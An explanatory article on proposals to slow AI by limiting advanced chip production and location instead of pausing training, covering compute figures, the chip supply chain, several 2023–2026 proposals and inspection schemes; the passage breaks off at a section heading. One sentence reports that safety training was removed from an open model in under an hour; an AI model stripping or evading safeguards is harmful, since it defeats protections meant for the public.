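# Restricting advanced AI chips instead of pausing AI training

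## AI chips, training runs and where AI progress comes from

Restricting advanced AI chips is a proposed way to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments would limit how many of the most advanced chips companies make, or control where and how those chips run. Researchers could still train any model and invent any algorithm that the available hardware allows. The proposal is an alternative to a training pause, which would forbid training runs above some size or capability regardless of the hardware available. Supporters argue that inspectors can find and count chips more easily than they can police software, and that a chip limit would harm fewer people than a broader ban. The main objection is that AI might come to need far fewer chips, or different ones.

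An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. AI chips do many simple calculations at the same time, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. People still call Nvidia's chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors.

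### Training, inference and compute

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds data to the network, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions. Developers use AI chips for both training and inference. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 computing capacity about evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Limiting chips therefore restricts inference as well as training, whereas a training pause doesn't restrict inference.

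Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total, in the way that miles measure a journey. FLOP per second measures a rate, like miles per hour, and describes hardware. The two are related as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × running time

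Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips sustain in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

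Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little about the compute behind newer models, some of which have probably used more. If the chips sustain 30 percent of their 8-bit peak, which is an assumption and not a figure from xAI, each H100 performs about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run would then need 8.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 9.7 million chip-days, and a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish it in 97 days. If the developer used 16-bit numbers, which roughly halve a chip's speed, the same cluster would need more than six months.

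The formula also shows that developers can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. With 25,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about thirteen months. Up to a point, a chip shortage slows a run of a given size rather than preventing it, and forces the developer to choose between that run and other uses of the chips.

### More compute and better algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Discussions of the pace of AI progress usually focus on compute and algorithms.

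Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable at any given time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. Developers achieved this by buying more chips and faster ones.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a developer can reach a given capability with less compute. The standard example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but the design used both much more efficiently.

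Effective compute combines the two sources of AI progress by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In a hypothetical year when physical training compute grows fivefold and better methods halve the compute needed for any given result, effective compute grows tenfold. If a chip limit held physical compute flat and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still double every year. Any estimate of how far a chip limit would slow AI therefore depends heavily on how much of AI progress comes from better algorithms.

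Grok 4 suggests that compute alone may not be enough to make a model much better than its rivals. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, xAI trained it on more data than anyone had used for an earlier model. Yet testers did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

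Algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers find better methods largely by trying them, and the trials use compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and other labs show a similar pattern. A chip limit might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, even though it wouldn't restrict algorithm research itself, but how much is disputed.

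### How companies make an AI chip

The case for controlling compute rather than the other inputs begins with chips being physical objects. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, by contrast, are detectable in large numbers, easy to quantify and possible to withhold, and that their supply chain is unusually concentrated.

That chain starts with design. Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people and take a year or longer to design an advanced AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS. Google, Amazon and Huawei also design chips. Some designers share the work. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).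 The finished design is a set of files that specify the chip's layout.

Most designers send those files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates, on thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers. It makes the dies for nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly at plants in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

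A factory needs an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which can weigh 165 tons and produce features smaller than a virus.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the logic die with data quickly. This memory is the chip's most expensive component, and most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI judged that a shortage of it was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the logic die in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimated that the components of all the AI chips produced for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in 2025 cost about $53 billion.

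The chips then go into servers, and the servers into data centers with their own networking, cooling and power supply. A single chip can draw about 1,000 watts. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, needs about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ownership is also concentrated here. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use.

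Huawei is the main exception to the dependence on TSMC. After US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei developed a separate manufacturing chain in China for its Ascend chips. These made up about 6 percent of the AI chips produced in 2025, but a smaller share of computing power. You and colleagues estimate the year's Ascend output at about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 percent of the world's new capacity.

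### How many chips exist and how fast the number grows

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and more than 66 percent of the computing capacity. Google came second in units, with Amazon, AMD and Huawei behind.

Measured by performance, cumulative sales also came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches the number of units only by coincidence. Not all of those chips were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, depending on the delay. The stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100-equivalents, or some two-thirds of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025, were sold that year.

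Epoch AI calculates that the AI chip capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the capacity of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025. Extrapolating the 2.5-fold growth rate to all of 2026 gives sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents for the year, which would bring the cumulative total above 50 million.

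Part of the growth comes from better chips rather than more chips. The performance of a single AI chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. A limit on the number of chips produced, but not on their performance, would therefore let the total compute produced each year keep growing at roughly that rate for as long as designers kept improving the chips.

All these totals are estimates, because most companies do not publish their sales. The 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two, and the totals include chips that owners have since retired. The H100-equivalent measures performance on paper, and chips with the same rating can differ in real use. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed new figures, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. Outsiders working from financial reports can make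 errors this large, though an inspector with access to factory records may find chips easy to count.

About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and xAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of all the AI compute in operation if the total was 16 million. The rest did other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. The five labs could therefore keep expanding for a while after a halt in chip production if they could outbid the other users.

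### The 2023 letter for a training pause

The best-known call for a training pause is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, published the letter on March 22, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

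More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" by an amount of compute, so a lab or regulator would have had to decide which planned training runs it covered.

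The letter's signatories also asked governments to track large pools of computing power. They quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and said that point had come.

The labs did not adopt the pause. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Training GPT-4 had taken OpenAI 90 to 100 days. By December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month. The pause proposed in 2023 covered training but not construction, so a lab that observed it could still have bought chips and built data centers. The Future of Life Institute has since made a stronger demand. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more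 than 134,000 signatures, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

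## What the proposal restricts and who has made it

A hardware control limits the production, sale, location or operation of AI chips, whatever software they run, whereas the 2023 letter proposed a limit on training.

### How a hardware control differs from other rules

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, contains a training limit and a hardware limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute that Grok 4 used. It would also place special rules on every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An inspector has to find and count chips to enforce the cluster limit, but has to learn what a set of chips computed and for how long to enforce the training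 limit.

MIRI set the chip limit at 16 partly to fit the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, according to *Article V* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which carries the treaty's text. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

A ban on algorithm research goes further than either limit. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* would control some AI research and ban some, and it would let a technical secretariat move the boundary between the two. A scientist could in principle break such a rule without using an AI chip. If only hardware were controlled, the same work would be legal, though experiments might become harder to run.

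A moratorium on building data centers temporarily keeps chips out of one territory. Factories still make the chips, and buyers can install them in another country or store them until the moratorium ends.

Export controls are harder to distinguish from this proposal because they also limit the sale and location of chips, but a hardware control intended to slow AI has to restrict the strongest developers as well. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a US rule meant to keep a middle group of countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. While demand for chips exceeds supply, those that such a rule stops one country's companies from buying go to another's, and the world's total hardly changes.

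Some proposals use chips only as evidence of training runs. In *Building the Pause Button*, the campaign group PauseAI calls for governments to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can start a dangerous training run. The law would forbid the run itself. If companies could still buy as many chips as they liked for permitted uses, the result would be a training pause with a good method of enforcement.

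| Rule | Making new AI chips | A new training run on installed chips | Algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production limit | Capped or stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limit on location or operation | Allowed | Allowed where and how the chips may run | Allowed |
| Training pause | Allowed | Forbidden above a threshold | Allowed |
| Ban on algorithm research | Allowed | Allowed with permitted methods | Partly forbidden |
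| Stop on data-center building | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Export control on a rival | Allowed, with some buyers excluded | Allowed | Allowed |

### From a cap to a buyback

The mildest production limit is a cap on yearly output. Suppose the total stock of chips is about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and governments then hold yearly sales to the 2025 level of about 13 million. The stock would grow by 26 percent in the first year and 21 percent in the second. On the recent trend, it would more than double each year.

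Since chips get faster every year, the cap would have to measure performance rather than count chips. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It does this with a formula that US export rules also use. The formula multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each input. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high and gives almost the same score, so a designer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. The formula ignores memory and the links between chips, so a cap would give designers good reason to improve both.

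Governments could instead freeze the performance of each chip and let factories make as many as they liked. Capacity sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, with better chips and larger numbers of chips each contributing a factor of about 1.6. Either capping the number of chips or freezing their performance would therefore remove only about half of the growth, measured in doublings. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), the announcement of a scenario about a US-China agreement on AI, also wanted to ban research into more efficient chips and reduce factory capacity. Rapid AI development would then take longer to resume if a country left the agreement.

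A halt would end new chip production. A forum post titled *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* suggested nearly that, a 95 percent cut for a few years. At the sales rate projected for 2026, the remaining 5 percent would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 3 percent of the total sold so far. Its author hoped that the heads of the chip companies might voluntarily act against their business interests. A reply pointed out that any company that refused to join would profit enormously, which is the usual argument for making such a limit a law.

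Even a complete halt on new chips would leave existing chips in use until they fail. To reduce that stock faster, governments would have to buy or confiscate chips and destroy them. Only this option takes away compute that developers already have, but it also raises the value of any hidden chips.

Other hardware controls let the chips exist but regulate where or how they run. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would send new and existing chips to audited data centers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has proposed a pause button for AI hardware. MIRI's treaty also allows continued chip production, though *Article VII*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions a production shutdown as an alternative.

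### Hard cases

Graphics cards for gaming can train and run small AI models, but they aren't designed mainly for that purpose. A rule that defines AI chips by purpose would therefore leave them out, and a manufacturer might then sell AI chips as gaming cards. A performance threshold avoids this problem. MIRI puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a single gaming card is far below the treaty's cluster threshold, but between 50 and 160 of them together would reach it. Price is a cruder guide. An H100 costs about $40,000, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* infers that a cheaper phone or laptop can't contain a chip of that type. The powerful desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI work are harder to classify, and a regulator would have to decide whether they count as AI chips.

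A chip sold only for inference counts as an AI chip under the definition, and a seller cannot know what a buyer will later run on it. Developers also use inference within training, when a model produces many attempts at a problem and software scores them. An exemption for inference chips would therefore let through much of the hardware the limit is meant to restrict.

A developer who tried to get around the restriction by linking many weaker chips would get much less done than their combined speed suggests, because the connections between them are slow and each chip has little memory. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and that run used proper AI chips in different places. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world,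 more than any government could enlist in secret. The estimate is based on today's methods and stock of devices. If output of consumer hardware approached twice the current level, Plan A would consider tradable production quotas on it, or chips redesigned to be useless for AI training. A production limit on AI chips alone doesn't cover a network of weaker chips. MIRI's cluster rule does, if those chips count as AI chips, because it applies to networked chips as well as chips in one building.

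A limit on AI chip production would still allow new training runs on existing chips. Even if production stopped entirely, a lab with a million H100-equivalents at 30 percent utilization could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute in about 100 days. Preventing a run of that size would require a limit on training or a smaller stock of installed chips.

### Gwern's argument from brain emulation

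Between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computer chips. He argued that a small team of programmers anywhere might write the last piece of software needed for an intelligent machine, but that nobody can make an advanced chip in a garage. He pointed to controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent. Berglas later told the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

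Berglas's proposal appears in a footnote to *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), a much longer treatment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who has since added newer figures. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Gwern was mainly concerned about whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking. Many people who wrote about the future of AI thought emulations were untrustworthy and might threaten human survival.

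The argument begins with the compute needed to emulate a brain. Estimates ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP per second, depending on how much of the brain's detail the simulation must include. Unless the lowest estimates are right, emulating a brain will require decades more of Moore's law.

Moore's law depends on mass production. Without chip factories, called fabs, researchers could still make discoveries, but each chip would be an expensive handmade item. The cost of a leading fab rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, and by 2015 TSMC was planning one that would cost more than $26 billion. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, cost about as much after adjusting for inflation.

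These costs drove companies out. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features of 130 nanometers, an old standard, but only five could make them at 22 or 20. Gwern compares the industry to a bow tie. Many designs and materials enter on one side, products for every field of life leave on the other, and everything passes through a few factories in the knot. A government or coalition of governments can regulate those factories, and so slow Moore's law and the arrival of brain emulation.

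Gwern argues that strict regulation would not push chip production into many smaller factories, because the economies of scale are too strong. If companies did scatter production, their costs would rise and progress would slow, which is what the regulators wanted. He also doubts that anyone could hide a competitive fab, given its size and its need for power and water. Secret laboratories do make drugs, but the processes are simple and some are a century old. Nuclear weapons seem to him a better comparison than drugs, since many people in the 1940s expected them to spread everywhere, yet 67 years after Hiroshima only eight countries had them.

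Gwern also collected examples of accidents that disrupted production. In 2010 a voltage drop interrupted the power at a Toshiba memory plant for about 0.07 seconds and cut world output of that kind of memory by 7.5 percent for the quarter. In 2011 floods in Thailand hit factories that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Gwern estimated that the floods delayed the fall in hard drive prices by two years, and prices did not return to their earlier trend afterwards. The Toshiba case is good evidence that output is fragile. The hard drive case is weaker evidence because the industry was also merging into three companies at the time, and reduced competition can keep prices high too.

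Gwern did not recommend any of this. He declined to argue that slowing Moore's law would be good, and warned that more expensive computing would hurt poor countries and delay economic growth. He thought terrorism against fabs would fail, was almost certain that no government would ever attack fabs to delay AI, and considered Chinese cooperation a remote possibility.

Chip production has become even more concentrated since then. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support, according to *Article VI* from If Anyone Builds It.

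The step about compute does not transfer as easily. Gwern thought that emulation would certainly need powerful hardware, whereas AI designed from scratch might need much less if someone found efficient algorithms. He reasoned that slower hardware would therefore make designed AI more likely to arrive before emulation. Designed AI did come first, and the argument can be applied to it only because it has so far needed huge numbers of chips. If it stops needing them, the argument will apply only to brain emulation.

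### The proposals of 2026

In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, technology executive Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026) calls for a full halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators destined for data-center training clusters. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements on chip fabrication. Knaan Harpaz presents this as the only measure that can deal with the danger, and begins the argument with models whose parameters anyone can download.

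Open models trail the best closed ones by three to fifteen months, depending on the measure. Researchers have removed the safety training from one of them, Meta's Llama 3 70B, in under an hour on one GPU, for less than $2.50. A leading lab's safeguards therefore protect the public only until an open model becomes equally capable, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Knaan Harpaz concludes that governments have to restrict the compute available for training dangerous models. He thinks it would be impractical to control how companies use the compute they already have, because a data center, unlike a chip factory, is easy to hide.

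The halt would only partly solve the open-model problem. If the leading labs can reach a dangerous capability with the chips they already own, another developer with a large cluster may follow and publish its model, and better algorithms will reduce the number of chips it needs. The halt would mainly limit how far beyond that point either could go. Knaan Harpaz concedes that existing chips may be enough for dangerous training runs. He also worries that models which improve by "thinking longer" on ordinary hardware could escape the moratorium. He expects the halt to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession, and he accepts both. In his rough sketch, production could resume once researchers could give meaningful guarantees about how models behave, make published models resist the removal of safeguards, and rely on an international agreement with monitoring. His wording would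 let a buyer declare that its chips were for inference and train models on them later.

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger went further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and to shut down much of the work of the companies that supply those factories. Krueger presents this as a way for governments to avoid choosing between spying on everyone who might misuse AI and letting anyone build weapons with it. He argues that if the necessary compute no longer exists, governments have less reason to watch ordinary computer users.

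Under Krueger's plan, governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand over unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to monitor former industry employees in case some tried to restart it in secret. He believes consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in the past decade. TSMC makes processors for those devices too, so governments would still have to decide which of its production lines to close. He expects the plan to work less well with each year of delay, as chips spread and manufacturing knowledge advances.

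Krueger and Knaan Harpaz disagree about whether governments know where most AI chips are. Krueger thinks they do, because data centers need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. If he is right, a buyback could remove most of the installed stock. But if Knaan Harpaz is right, a covert project might keep its chips through the buyback and end up with a larger share of the world's compute than before.

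Plan A* appeared in July 2026, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its author works at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum, and is apparently Oliver Habryka, who leads it. The name contrasts it with Plan A, in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A, and warns that this hardware would make AI progress far more explosive if the deal collapsed. A commenter on that piece concluded that policy should focus on the hardware and the factories that make it.

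Plan A* follows the same logic, keeping many of Plan A's measures but making restrictions on the supply of compute the central one. Algorithm research would continue, but the plan's author expects it to go much more slowly because chips would be scarce. He thinks this slowdown alone would delay the most dangerous AI by 15 to 30 years in many of the futures he considers plausible. This estimate is a personal judgment from a forum comment, and it depends on how much algorithmic progress needs large amounts of compute and on how severe the restrictions are. The comment gives no figure for their severity.

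### The argument in four premises

The proposals differ in severity, but the case for limiting chips instead of training or research can be written as one argument:

1. Governments can enforce a limit on AI chips. They can find and control enough factories and chips that no developer, including a covert project, gets around it on a scale that matters.
2. Governments would adopt the limit and keep it. At a minimum this means the United States, China and the countries that host the main suppliers.
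3. The costs stay contained. They fall mostly on AI developers and chip companies, and the limit harms fewer people than a broader ban would.
4. Fewer chips slow dangerous AI substantially, even while researchers remain free to improve algorithms.

If all four premises are true, governments that want to slow AI have a strong reason to limit chips and leave training and research alone. Even the people who make the proposals don't support all the premises equally. Gwern argued at length for the first and doubted the second. Krueger relies on the third. Knaan Harpaz barely defends it, because he expects a recession and thinks the danger justifies one. Plan A* relies most on the fourth.

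The premises also have to hold for the same version of the limit. A high cap on chip production might win broad support and cost little, but compute would keep growing. Destroying most of the world's AI chips would probably slow AI a lot, but it would require the most from every government that had to agree.

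## How chip limits would be enforced, compared with limits on training

How hard a chip limit is to enforce depends mostly on whether it covers existing chips. New chips have to pass through a few factories, where inspectors can count them. Installed chips, perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, are spread across buildings that range from data centers using as much power as a city to offices with a few servers.

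### Counting new chips at the factory

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, recommends that inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. They would stop production at any fab where they could not do this. This is plausible because only a handful of plants worldwide perform each critical step.

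Inspectors inside a fab would compare inputs with outputs. Suppose each wafer holds 60 AI logic dies and 70 percent of them usually work. A plant that starts 10,000 wafers should then deliver about 420,000 good dies. If it delivers 380,000, either the yield was unusually low or someone removed 40,000. Yields vary, and the manufacturer knows its own far better than an inspector does, so it could still cheat if inspectors relied on wafer counts alone.

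High-bandwidth memory provides a second way to count chips. If each chip needs six stacks, 40,000 diverted dies would need 240,000 stacks, and three companies make nearly all of the world's supply. To hide the diversion, conspirators would have to falsify records at both the fab and a memory plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes using cameras, employee interviews and chain-of-custody records, in which each company documents every transfer of components.

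Arms control offers a partial precedent for monitoring chips. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite this example in their commentary on MIRI's treaty, but concede that chips are harder to monitor because their appearance reveals little about what they can do. A briefcase can also hold hundreds of bare dies, although these are useless until packaged with memory. On closer inspection, current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, so inspectors could leave most other chip production alone.

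Enforcing a production quota requires checking chip designs as well as counting chips, because a faster chip uses up more of the quota. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both among fab inspectors' tasks. MIRI's treaty would let an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap annual production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth. The cap is meant to lengthen breakout time, the time a country would need to build superintelligence once it started trying.

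A complete halt to chip production is easier to verify than a quota, because satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a plant is idle. But a plant that also makes phone chips would stay open, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would still have to check what it produced.

Lithography machines need stricter rules than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins an agreement, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves. Under their proposal, chip sales between members would normally be approved, but every Executive Council member would have to consent to each sale of manufacturing equipment. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the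 agreement.

A government could also try to build a fab in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* calls this infeasible today for frontier AI chips because the plant would have to be so large and complex. Other governments could watch for new plants and for purchases of equipment and wafers. If dangerous AI could be developed with fewer or simpler chips, a smaller and cruder plant would be enough, and *How to Catch a GPU* expects secret fabs to become feasible. Governments would then have to track manufacturing equipment as closely as chips.

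The argument that concentrated chip production makes limits enforceable is weakest for China. Measured by rated speed, Huawei now supplies the country with more AI compute than Nvidia does, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Inspectors at TSMC would not see Huawei's new chips, which are made in plants that only the Chinese government can open to inspectors. Huawei's output is still a small share of the world's, but without access to those plants, a production limit would not stop it from growing.

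### Registering the chips that already exist

Factory inspectors can do nothing about chips that have already left. Scher and colleagues reject the argument that new chips will soon far outnumber this old stock and make it unimportant. They think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2026 can still train it after the supply of chips elsewhere has grown.

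MIRI's treaty begins with a register of AI chips. Owners would have to report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to their government, which would pass the location, type and quantity of the chips to an international technical body. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, and each would have to convince the others that its entries were complete.

The proposed timetable starts with the largest clusters. The table lists each deadline alongside the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit on training, if its chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed.

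| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

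Each deadline falls at about the time an unregistered cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run started on the first day. Such deadlines don't work for the very largest sites, because a cluster of 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. Governments would have to know about a cluster that large before the agreement began, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already do.

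Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than small ones because they use more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before any cooling. That much power needs transmission lines, which satellites can photograph. Aluminum smelters use comparable amounts, so inspectors might have to visit them all to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. Sixteen H100s, however, draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

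Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The limit in their draft treaty for MIRI is 16 chips, which falls within that most difficult range. The draft is inconsistent about the deadline. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest.

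After registration, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would mostly stay where they are and accept monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility, but they would still own the chips and could use them over the internet, as cloud customers do now. Moving chips later would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because owners could otherwise report chips as scrap and then repair them.

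Individual chips could remain privately owned. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales so that nobody secretly built a new cluster from them.

### Plan A's inspected sites

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries work in the factories. The two governments then trace existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide. The rest appear in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

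The scenario estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would move those chips to licensed data centers called whitesites, where each could audit the other.

Finding 98.5 percent of chips would be hardest in China, because the customer record for a smuggled chip names the wrong owner. According to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), buyers in China had acquired about 660,000 H100-equivalents through smuggling by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's chips, which implies a total of about 2 million. To miss no more than 1.5 percent of that total, or 30,000, investigators would have to find at least 95 percent of the smuggled chips. They might manage it with full help from the Chinese government, or if most of the smuggled chips are in large data centers. Plan A's search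 would also take place some years from now, when today's smuggled chips would be a smaller share of the total. Still, the 98.5 percent estimate looks optimistic if the government wants to hide them, and the consequences of a covert project depend on how many chips it keeps.

Whitesites differ from a simple chip limit because labs continue to train models inside them, up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China set and raise together. Auditors therefore have to know how the chips are being used as well as where they are. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

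### Location checks and remote authorization

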